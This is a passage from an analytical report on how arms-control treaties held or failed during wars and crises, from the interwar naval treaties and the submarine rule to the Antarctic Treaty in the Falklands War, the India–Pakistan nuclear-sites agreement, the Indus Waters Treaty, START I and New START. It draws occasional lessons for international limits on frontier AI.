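Two obligations continued even then. A belligerent could not turn a ship it had scrapped under the treaty back into a warship, and it could not seize a warship that its yards were building for another country. In August 1914, Britain had seized two battleships built for the Ottoman Empire.

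The parties outside the war had to consult about changing the treaty among themselves, and if they failed to agree, any of them could suspend it too. This sensibly protected a neutral party whose rival was now free to build, but it meant that one party's war could release all five from their obligations. After the war, the parties were to hold a conference on whether the treaty needed changes.

No party seems to have invoked Article XXII. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, while both were bound by the treaty, but neither faced a serious enemy at sea.

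### Failure in peacetime

The Washington Treaty ended through its ordinary exit clause, Article XXIII, which let any party terminate the treaty for everyone on two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. It had no supreme-interests clause that would have let a party leave sooner. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty a relative success and cites it as a reason not to allow individual withdrawal from an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up with the parties.

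Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Its navy had long resented being limited to 60 per cent of the American and British totals. In a statement reproduced by ibiblio, the United States pointed out that the treaty was still in force and that two years remained to find a replacement. But Japan demanded equality, and when the others refused, it left the next naval conference in January 1936.

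The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits the size and guns of individual ships but not a navy's total tonnage. In a statement to a Senate committee, available on ibiblio, an American official conceded that Japan and Italy had not signed, but hoped that the new treaty's flexibility would make it "more enduring" than the old one.

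The treaty's flexibility mostly helped the parties to relax its limits. It lowered the maximum gun size for battleships from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the change by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the United States switched its new battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain could not wait for Japan's decision and had already designed its new battleships around 14-inch guns.

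Article 25, the escalator clause, let the parties exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did. In February 1938 Japan refused to disclose whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States then gave three months' notice that they would drop the limit. The Times still saw "a bare possibility" of halting the race during those three months, according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*. On 30 June, the two countries and France signed a protocol, listed in the State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They had underestimated the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was already under construction and displaced about 64,000 tons.

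### The suspensions of 1939

The 1936 treaty had its own wartime suspension clause, Article 24, which was looser than Article XXII. A belligerent could suspend any or all of its obligations and had to notify the other parties promptly, but not in advance. After the war, the obligations would resume only on a date the parties agreed on.

Britain suspended the treaty under the clause on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. Its note, quoted in a State Department letter (1939), cited both the war and Article 24. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India also suspended the treaty. *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (1939) reproduces the French notice of 10 September.

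The United States was neutral, but it too planned to suspend its obligations. Article 24 required the remaining parties to consult first. On 21 September the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, asked in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)* what France and Italy (a party since 1938) intended to do. He told them the United States' own plans in the same message, so the consultation was largely a formality. On 2 October the United States suspended all its obligations, as Hull (1939) informed London in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*.

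Legally, this went almost exactly as the drafters had planned. The governments gave notice under the right article and did not have to break the treaty. But within a month of the outbreak of war, the suspension also covered the most important neutral country. The treaty then expired as scheduled on 31 December 1942, during the war, so there was nothing left to resume afterwards.

The suspension of the 1936 treaty had some practical effect. For example, the treaty would have limited the American *Essex*-class carriers, which displaced about 27,000 tons, to 23,000. But most of the rearmament had started earlier, after the Washington limits expired.

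### How fast the navies grew

Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the Washington Treaty expired. The United States and Japan followed that autumn.

| Navy | Battleships begun, 1922–36 | Battleships begun, 1937–41 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 10 |
| Britain | 2 | 8 |
| Japan | 0 | 4 |

The navies did not finish all of these ships, partly because carriers had become more useful. The United States had seven fleet carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By August 1945 it had 28 fleet and light carriers, along with 71 smaller escort carriers.

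In debates about pausing AI development, some people cite this growth as evidence that limits lead to a surge later. While the treaties held back shipbuilding, aircraft kept improving, so the carriers that the United States built in the 1940s were far more powerful than those it could have built in the 1920s. On this view, Japan might not have attacked if the United States had built steadily, because the eventual size of the American fleet would have been less surprising.

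The opposing view is that the war caused the expansion, and that a war with Japan would have led to huge American shipbuilding with or without the treaties. The timing supports this. Congress approved its largest pre-war increase, of about 70 per cent, in July 1940, more than three years after the Washington limits ended but only a month after France fell. The treaties had not been the main restraint on American building earlier either, since the United States did not authorise a fleet up to the full treaty limits until 1934. Total naval tonnage appears to have surged in the American navy but not in most others, though the figures are unreliable because they mix warships with support vessels.

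The limits probably did cause some bunching in battleship construction. They had made the three largest navies pause replacement during the same years, so many ships were due for replacement when the pause ended. But the pause also reduced the capacity to build new ones. Britain had lost so many of its armour makers that it had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia for its new warships.

The surge influenced Japan's decision to attack by giving it a reason to go to war quickly, before the United States became much stronger. This is not the effect the storage argument suggests. In late 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one, higher than the ratio it had rejected in 1934. Its planners calculated that the American programme would cut this to about 30 per cent by 1944.

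### A rule for submarines

The naval powers had meanwhile tried to prevent another campaign like that of the First World War, when German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. At the Washington conference Britain proposed abolishing submarines, which Lord Lee, the head of its navy ministry, called "a weapon of murder and piracy". The other delegations wanted to keep their submarines. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, the delegations settled on a treaty that required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships and made violators liable to punishment as if for piracy. The treaty also banned gas. France did not ratify the treaty, and it never came into force.

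The Italian delegate suggested defining "merchant ship". Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, replied that no term in international law was better understood. The conference left the term undefined, which later caused much of the trouble.

The 1930 London treaty was another attempt to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships, this time without criminal penalties. Under Article 22, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and either land or another ship was near. When the rest of the treaty expired, this rule continued "without limit of time", according to the Polish government's *Procès-Verbal*, the 1936 document that invited other states to join.

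In June 1935 the head of the British navy ministry told Parliament that Germany had agreed never to return to unrestricted submarine warfare (Hansard, 1935). Germany formally accepted a rule against it on 23 November 1936. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* also lists the United States, Britain, Japan, Italy, France and the Soviet Union as parties. By July 1938, 48 states had joined, so no major belligerent could claim that the rule did not apply to it.

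### From the *Athenia* to unrestricted warfare

On the evening of 3 September 1939, hours after Britain suspended the building limits, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed without warning the British liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland. More than 110 people died, 28 of them Americans. The commander, Fritz-Julius Lemp, had mistaken the liner for an armed warship. The attack violated his orders, which then required submarines to follow the London rule. Germany denied responsibility, altered the submarine's log and accused Winston Churchill, who was running the British navy, of arranging the explosion.

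The British saw the sinking as evidence that Germany had returned to its old methods. They had already planned to arm merchant ships, and a 1938 handbook allowed the crews to fire first if the enemy began sinking ships without warning. The navy now told them that this had happened. It also told merchant ships to report submarines by radio, and on 1 October it announced that they had orders to ram submarines if possible.

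Germany relaxed its restrictions in stages, which the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by PHDN, traces in detail:

- In September it allowed attacks on ships in convoy, ships that used their radios on seeing a submarine, and unlit ships in the English Channel at night.
- On 17 October it allowed attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.
- On 24 November it warned neutrals that their ships were no longer safe around Britain and off the French coast.
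- In January 1940 it allowed attacks on all ships in parts of the Bristol Channel and the North Sea, and then near enemy coasts wherever it could blame mines. It exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships.

The plan to blame mines suggests that Germany still cared how neutrals viewed the sinkings, though mainly as a reason to hide its responsibility for them. In August 1940 Germany declared a wide zone around Britain where its forces would attack any ship.

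The United States abandoned the rule much faster. Its navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. The attack on Pearl Harbor had begun about four and a half hours earlier. American submarines still carried a manual requiring them to follow the London rule.

The U.S. Navy had decided on unrestricted submarine warfare before Pearl Harbor, according to a historian cited in Fenrick's *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*. It had built long-range submarines and planned to cut off Japan's imports, and the attack gave it the occasion to act. Some accounts call the order a reprisal, but the United States could hardly have established in one afternoon that Japan was violating the submarine rule.

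### The trial of Admiral Dönitz

After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The prosecution accused him of waging unrestricted submarine warfare from the first day of the war. Dönitz replied that the navy had begun the war under rules copied almost word for word from the London text.

The judges refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because those ships worked so closely with the navy. But they found that sinking neutral ships in declared zones broke the rule, since the parties had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them. They also found that he had broken the rule by ordering his crews not to rescue survivors. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, argued that rescue was too dangerous. The judges answered, in the passage reproduced by PHDN, that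 a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

Despite these findings, the tribunal did not punish Dönitz for breaking the submarine rule. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway. It also cited written answers in which Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison on other grounds, chiefly for waging aggressive war.

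Mallison and Mallison argue that the tribunal should not have found a violation over the zones, because the rule does not mention them, which could equally mean that they were legal. They add that Britain had pressed most neutral ships into its war effort by refusing port services to those without a British warrant. The tribunal's reading is probably better, because the text names two exceptions and zones are not among them. But the tribunal refused to punish the violation, so the rule remained in force without any real penalty for breaking it. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* still lists the rule as in force.

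### Why the gas ban held and the submarine rule did not

Unrestricted submarine warfare offered a far greater military advantage than gas. Churchill's advisers thought gas would not be decisive against Germany, whereas submarines could sink the imports that Britain and Japan needed to feed themselves and run their industries. German submarines sank about 14 million tons of merchant shipping during the war. American submarines sank roughly five million tons, more than half of Japan's losses, even though their torpedoes often failed until late 1943.

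Fear of retaliation did little to protect merchant ships. The British navy had driven most German merchant ships off the oceans within weeks, so Germany had few left to lose. Japan's submarines concentrated on warships, and the United States could replace merchant ships much faster than Japan could sink them. Fenrick points out that the submarine rule favoured countries with strong surface fleets, which could stop enemy trade without submarines. The gas ban protected the great powers more equally, because most of them could use gas and be attacked with it.

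Following the submarine rule could also get a submarine's crew killed. To stop and search a ship, a submarine had to surface, where a single hit could sink it. Arming merchant ships made this much more dangerous. Kranzbühler asked the Nuremberg judges to imagine a fast liner escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. A submarine could sink the liner without warning because it was under escort, but if the same guns were on the liner itself, then under the prosecution's reading, the submarine had to surface and wait for the liner to fire.

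Rescuing survivors was also harder than obeying the gas ban, which an army could do by leaving its shells in storage. Submarines had little room for survivors, and aircraft made it dangerous to stay near them. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British troopship *Laconia* and found that it was carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners. The captain radioed for help and promised not to attack rescue ships. Dönitz sent more submarines, which towed lifeboats towards Africa. An American bomber attacked the rescuers, although one submarine was displaying a red cross, and Dönitz then forbade further rescues.

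The submarine rule was also easier to erode gradually than the ban on gas. Each side could argue about what counted as a merchant ship or active resistance, and each German relaxation went only a little further than the last. There was no comparable way to use a little gas. This may also help explain why the sinking of the *Athenia* started an escalation while the gas incidents at Jasło and Bari did not. Legro adds that the German navy wanted a submarine campaign, whereas the German army had little interest in gas.

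A paper in a colloquium series at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs instead emphasises the public campaigns after the First World War, which made gas uniquely shameful while submarines became an accepted weapon. The American record fits this explanation, but it also fits the military incentives. The United States had entered the First World War largely because of German submarine attacks and was legally bound by the London rule, but it dropped the rule within hours of entering the Second. Yet it observed the ban on gas, which it had never ratified, until the war ended.

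## The Antarctic Treaty in the Falklands War and the India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan have both held, even though parties to each later fought each other. Both required much less of those states than the London submarine rule did. A natural explanation is that the states had little to gain by breaking them and gave up little by keeping them. The Indus Waters Treaty helps to test this explanation, because India kept it through several wars and then put it "in abeyance" in 2025.

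### A line at 60° South

Britain and Argentina were among the twelve states that signed the Antarctic Treaty. Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though military personnel may support scientific work there. Article V bans nuclear explosions. Article VII requires every station to be "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). Article IV freezes the parties' claims to territory.

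The Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60° South. It does not affect rights on the high seas there, so how it applies to warships is less clear than how it applies on land. It has no clause on war, and in 1982 its parties had no ordinary way to withdraw.

The Falklands War began on 2 April 1982, when Argentina invaded the islands. It took place entirely north of 60°S, the northern limit of the Antarctic Treaty area, though its last action came within about 60 kilometres of that line.

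| Place | Latitude | Events of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Falkland Islands | 51–52° S | Main fighting, April to June |
| South Georgia | 54–55° S | Argentina took it on 3 April and Britain retook it on 25 April |
| Sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* | 55° S | 323 dead on 2 May |
| Southern Thule | 59° 27′ S | British forces captured an Argentine station on 20 June |
| South Orkney Islands | About 60° 40′ S | No fighting, although each country had a station there |

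Britain and Argentina both had people in the area covered by the Antarctic Treaty. Two days after Argentina surrendered, a British minister gave figures from the latest exchange of information under the treaty, which are recorded in Hansard's *British Antarctic Territory*. Britain had four bases and 58 people in the area it claims. Argentina had nine bases there, with 158 people, not counting dependants.

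On 7 April 1982 a member of Parliament asked for extra protection for the British Antarctic Territory. The defence minister Peter Blaker replied that the treaty prohibited military measures there and bound Argentina too (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 April 1982 vol 21 c342W*, 1982). The next day the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that inspections supported the conclusion that Argentina was observing the treaty (Hansard). But Britain was not relying on the treaty alone, and that same day its embassy in Washington asked the Americans to seek Argentine assurances that the British stations would be safe.

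A US Department of State memorandum of 14 April put the chance of an Argentine attack in Antarctica at no more than one in ten, even if fighting broke out around the Falklands, unless heavy naval losses drove Argentina to strike back wherever it could. Capturing the stations would bring no military advantage, and under Article IV it would not strengthen Argentina's claim. An attack on unarmed scientists would bring wide condemnation, and the other parties, including the Soviet Union, would oppose it. It would also damage an arrangement that was about to produce rules on fishing and minerals favourable to Argentina.

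This is better evidence for the low-gain explanation than most, because American officials gave that explanation before they knew the outcome. The exception they allowed for occurred when Argentina lost the *General Belgrano* and 323 of its crew, yet Argentina still left the stations alone. However, its fleet stayed close to home after the sinking and the southern winter was beginning, so it may have had little opportunity to attack them.

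### What the treaty added

The Antarctic Treaty helped to protect the British Antarctic Survey's station at Signy, in the South Orkneys, by removing a reason to attack it. Under Article IV, Argentina would have gained nothing in law by occupying Signy, whereas it could hope to gain South Georgia by occupying it. Argentine troops captured the Survey's station on South Georgia, but nobody attacked Signy, although it was only about 50 kilometres from Orcadas, an Argentine base. Low military value does not fully explain why Signy was left alone, because the station on South Georgia had hardly more.

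Britain treated the line similarly. It removed the Argentines from Southern Thule but not from Orcadas, although it claimed both places. In December a member of Parliament asked why 132 Argentine military personnel could remain in British Antarctic Territory when Argentina had not yet agreed that hostilities were over. According to Hansard, the minister, Cranley Onslow, answered that Britain had no evidence that their purposes were not peaceful, so removing them would be "contrary to the Antarctic treaty". Britain had just won the war and could probably have expelled them, though this would have angered the treaty's other parties and put Britain's own stations at risk.

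Antarctic institutions also kept working during the war. CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982) lists two Argentine and two British participants at a meeting on Antarctic marine life in Hobart, Australia, from 7 to 11 June. On 8 June, Argentine aircraft bombed two British landing ships in the Falklands and killed about 50 men. The committee belonged to a separate 1980 convention that had grown out of the Antarctic Treaty's meetings.

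Britain and Argentina were both consultative parties to the treaty, which gave them a vote. The consultative parties opened talks on Antarctic minerals in Wellington on 14 June 1982, the day of the Argentine surrender. Their next regular meeting was in Canberra in September 1983, and *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System* shows that both countries approved all eight of the meeting's recommendations.

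It is harder to tell whether the war affected inspections, because observers usually visit in the southern summer and the war ended before the next one. Inspections resumed without apparent difficulty. American observers visited the Argentine station Jubany and the British station Faraday in 1985, according to the USA Antarctic Observer Team's *1985 United States Antarctic Observer Team Report* (1985). In January 1989, the year before Britain and Argentina restored diplomatic relations, British and New Zealand observers inspected Orcadas and another Argentine station, according to the catalogue entry for their report, *Antarctic Treaty* (1989), by the New Zealand Ministry of External Relations and Trade and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

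### The agreement on nuclear sites

India and Pakistan made their agreement because they feared attacks on their nuclear sites. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Pakistan began receiving intelligence reports that India might do the same to Pakistani uranium enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that in 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their governments turned the promise into a written agreement on 31 December 1988.

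The India–Pakistan agreement consists of three short articles (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). Neither country may take any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other, or encourage anyone else to do so. Nuclear installations include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear material in any form, with no exception for military sites. Every 1 January, the two countries must tell each other the latitude and longitude of their installations.

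The agreement has no provisions on war, withdrawal, disputes or inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry it out, but India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave way.

The lists are deliberately vague, and all except those of 1999 are secret. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could be anywhere in an area of up to about 113 square kilometres. He also argues that each country is allowed to leave sites off its list. This is a generous reading, since the agreement refers to a party's "nuclear installations and facilities" without exception. An omitted site would still be legally protected, because the ban covers any nuclear installation, but an accidental attack on it would be more likely and a deliberate one easier to excuse.

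### From Kargil to May 2025

According to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024), the agreement on nuclear sites is the only instrument that India and Pakistan have implemented without fail. Mehmood likewise finds no verified attack, or plan for one, since 1988. One scare came on 28 May 1998, when Pakistan, hours before its first nuclear tests, warned India against attacking its nuclear sites, citing intelligence of a joint Indian and Israeli strike. India denied any such plan and said it stood by the agreement.

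The Kargil fighting of 1999 was a weak test of the India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites. Pakistani forces had occupied heights on the Indian side of the ceasefire line in Kashmir, and India used artillery and aircraft to drive them out but forbade its pilots to cross the line. Since India would not bomb supply depots a few kilometres inside Pakistani-held territory, it was unlikely to bomb a reactor even without the agreement.

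The fighting of 7–10 May 2025 tested the agreement much more severely. India attacked air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one at Sargodha. The nearby Kirana Hills contain tunnels where Pakistan is thought to have stored nuclear weapons, and claims soon spread online that India had hit the hills and caused a radiation leak. On 12 May Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, the Indian air force's director of operations, denied that India had struck the hills and said drily that he had not known of a nuclear installation there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said it knew of no radiation release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. In July the satellite-image analyst Damien Symon published an image that he thought showed an impact on the hillside.

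A stray missile on the hillside would not necessarily have violated the agreement, which prohibits only action "aimed at" damaging a nuclear installation. Pakistan does not appear to have accused India of a violation, and The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reported that the agreement had survived the fighting. But the lists are vague, which makes it difficult to show that an attacker knew what it was hitting.

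The yearly exchange of lists survived too. In April 2025, before the fighting, Pakistan had claimed the right to hold all its bilateral agreements with India in abeyance. The two countries still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026, as the Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) confirms. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that this was the 35th exchange in a row.

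### Little to gain, or too much to lose?

Mehmood attributes this record to self-interest, and keeping the agreement certainly requires little sacrifice. It doesn't limit what either country may build, and the lists reveal little. India proposed extending it to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998, but Pakistan refused. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces and relies on the threat to such targets to deter an Indian invasion, so it would have given up far more under the wider agreement. The existing agreement is easy to keep partly because the parties left out the limits that would have required large sacrifices, so its success is little evidence of how such limits would fare.

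It is less clear that breaking the agreement offered little gain. In the early 1980s, destroying Pakistan's enrichment plants might have kept it from getting the bomb for years. No agreement existed yet, and India probably held back because it expected Pakistan to retaliate and feared contamination near its own cities. Bombing the plants became nearly useless for disarming the enemy only after both countries had stocks of warheads. Fear of retaliation therefore fits the whole period better than lack of gain. It also fits the June 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, because Iran could not readily destroy comparable sites in Israel or the United States in return.

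The American analyst Toby Dalton regards the agreement as largely symbolic and thinks that deterrence protects the sites. Mehmood replies that the agreement obliges commanders to get political approval before striking a nuclear site, and that both armed forces presumably program the listed coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid. This is plausible but unproven because their war plans are secret, and coordinates that may be off by several kilometres would be of limited help to a missile crew. A more certain benefit is that the two governments can reassure each other every January without negotiating, even when they are barely speaking.

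### The Indus treaty

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960, with help from the World Bank. It gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 per cent of the water. Both countries kept to it through the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the Kargil fighting. Neither can withdraw on its own, because the treaty stays in force until both ratify another treaty ending it.

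On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty had survived several wars, but it broke down in this crisis, two weeks before the fighting began.

Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that "abeyance", the status India gave the treaty, has no standing in treaty law. India stopped attending the joint commission, sharing river data and taking part in dispute proceedings. It did not cut off Pakistan's water, mostly because it lacks the dams and canals to do so on a large scale. Like Sudland, which stayed under its missile cap because it had run out of engines, India was complying with the main limit for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. That may change.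 IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pakistan accused India of seeking to "weaponise water" with a tunnel linking the Chenab and Beas rivers.

*The river in between* (Khan, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 a Court of Arbitration in The Hague ruled that the treaty remains in force and that India cannot suspend it unilaterally. India calls the court illegally constituted and rejects the ruling. The treaty thus survives legally, at least in the court's view, but its procedures have stopped operating.

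India and Pakistan kept their nuclear agreement during the same crisis in which the Indus treaty broke down, and the differences between the two support the explanation that a treaty's survival depends on what each party gains and loses by keeping it. The nuclear agreement demands little of either country, while the Indus treaty restricts what India may build on the western rivers. Indian officials quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan ends terror* complain that the treaty takes no account of their country's larger population and need for clean energy. Suspending it let India punish Pakistan without using force. Pakistan is downstream and could not respond in kind, whereas it could answer an attack on a nuclear site with one of its own.

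This explanation accounts less well for the timing. India was also upstream in 1999, and it had similar complaints in 2016, when it reviewed the treaty after an attack on an army base but kept it. The treaty's drawbacks for India had grown gradually and gave it no obvious reason to stop in April 2025 in particular. The main change was that the Indian government was willing to go further in response to a terrorist attack, which an observer could not have learned from the treaty's first six decades.

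## US–Russian nuclear limits through the Soviet collapse and the war in Ukraine

In February 2023, Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges required by New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Russia and the United States were not at war with each other, but the United States was arming Ukraine against a Russian invasion. India did something similar two years later, when it stopped the procedures of the Indus treaty but left the rivers mostly flowing. START I, an earlier treaty in the same series as New START, had survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its two parties, in the 1990s.

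### Four heirs to one treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. Under generous counting rules, it limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before either side ratified the treaty, leaving its long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, the last three inherited more than 3,000 long-range warheads and at least as many tactical ones, meant for the battlefield. The tactical warheads were reportedly all back in Russia by the end of 1992, though no treaty required it.

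The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all parties to START I. Russia could have claimed the treaty alone, as it had claimed the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council, but it would then have been promising to destroy missiles in other countries and to admit American inspectors to bases it did not govern. Under Article I, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*, the four states "assume the obligations" of the Soviet Union. Article III, in the U.S. State Department's *Lisbon Protocol*, interprets "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" throughout the treaty to mean these four states. They had to divide the costs among themselves and let inspections work the same way on all their territory.

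Article V of the Lisbon Protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, required Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". Their leaders also promised in letters to the American president to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years. Russia was therefore to be the only one of the four states inheriting START I that kept nuclear weapons.

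Ukraine was the hardest to persuade. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than any country except the United States and Russia. In November 1993 its parliament ratified START I but declared that Article V did not bind Ukraine and that it would give up only 42 per cent of the warheads. Russia refused to bring START I into force until all three states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Ukraine's parliament was delaying the whole arrangement.

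### What Ukraine got for its warheads

The former American diplomat Steven Pifer recounts in *The Trilateral Process* that the United States had by then joined the talks between Russia and Ukraine, which had appeared to break down that September. On 14 January 1994 the three presidents agreed that Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. In exchange for the uranium in them, Russia would supply fuel rods for Ukrainian power stations. The United States promised at least $175 million to help destroy the missiles, silos and bombers.

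The first exchange was small, so neither side had to hand over everything before finding out whether the other would perform. Within ten months, Ukraine was to deliver at least 200 warheads and Russia fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, and START I entered into force the same day. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. The preamble of New START, in a copy published by Aspenia Online (2010), records that the parties to START I achieved that treaty's reductions.

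The succession worked mainly because the United States and Russia wanted the same result. The Wilson Center's *The Trilateral Process* adds that Ukraine expected more attention to its interests with the Americans in the talks. Ukraine also had less to give up than the number of warheads suggests. It held the weapons physically, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. To keep a usable arsenal, Ukraine would have had to build its own controls and eventually its own warheads during an economic collapse. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* calls the deal "win-win-win" and points out that it spared Ukraine the isolation of North Korea and Iran.

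START I is a weaker example of a treaty surviving than it may seem, because it was not yet in force when the Soviet Union dissolved. The successor states were also at peace with one another and wanted international recognition. If they had been fighting over the missiles, the Lisbon Protocol would have been much harder to negotiate.

### The Budapest Memorandum

On the day START I entered into force, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use or threaten force against it or coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three would seek help for it from the Security Council. All four countries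 agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The English text calls the commitments "assurances" because American officials had deliberately avoided "guarantees", although the Russian and Ukrainian texts use a word that usually means "guarantees". The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* describes the assurances as restatements of existing commitments that "lacked real teeth". In this respect the memorandum was weaker than the Belgian guarantee of 1839, but it had one of the same defects, since the most likely attacker was among the states making the promise.

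Russia broke the memorandum in 2014 by seizing and annexing Crimea, and again in February 2022 by invading the rest of Ukraine. When Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, did not attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state and that Russia had promised that state nothing. This contradicted the principle behind the Lisbon Protocol, under which obligations had survived the collapse of the Soviet Union.

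The United States and Britain later armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia, but the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige them to do either. The bargain was weak partly because Ukraine had transferred its last nuclear warheads to Russia by 1996 and could not easily reverse this, while Russia had to keep respecting Ukraine's borders indefinitely.

### How New START came apart

New START entered into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year, two data exchanges a year, frequent notifications, and a joint commission to settle disputes. In 2021 the two governments extended it to 5 February 2026.

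| Arrangement | When it stopped | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020 | Joint pause during the pandemic |
| Joint commission | After October 2021 | Russia called off the next session, in November 2022 |
| Data exchanges and most notifications | February–June 2023 | Russian suspension, then American countermeasures |
| Binding numerical limits | February 2026 | Expiry |
| New START's ban on interfering with monitoring satellites | February 2026 | Expiry |
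| Launch notices and hotlines | Still working in June 2026 | Based on separate agreements |

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, and the war kept them from resuming. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He called it absurd to let NATO countries inspect nuclear bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked, he alleged, with Western help. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks.

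Russia said it would still observe the central limits. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). As countermeasures, it withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. In late March a Russian diplomat said that Russia had stopped even its notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). Moscow soon clarified that it would keep sending launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement.

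The numerical limits seem to have roughly held. In January 2025 the US State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times, but it had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The United States relied largely on satellites, which can show silos, submarines and bombers but not how many warheads are inside a missile. It also had the results of more than 300 earlier inspections, but these were becoming dated.

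### Why the limits outlasted the inspections

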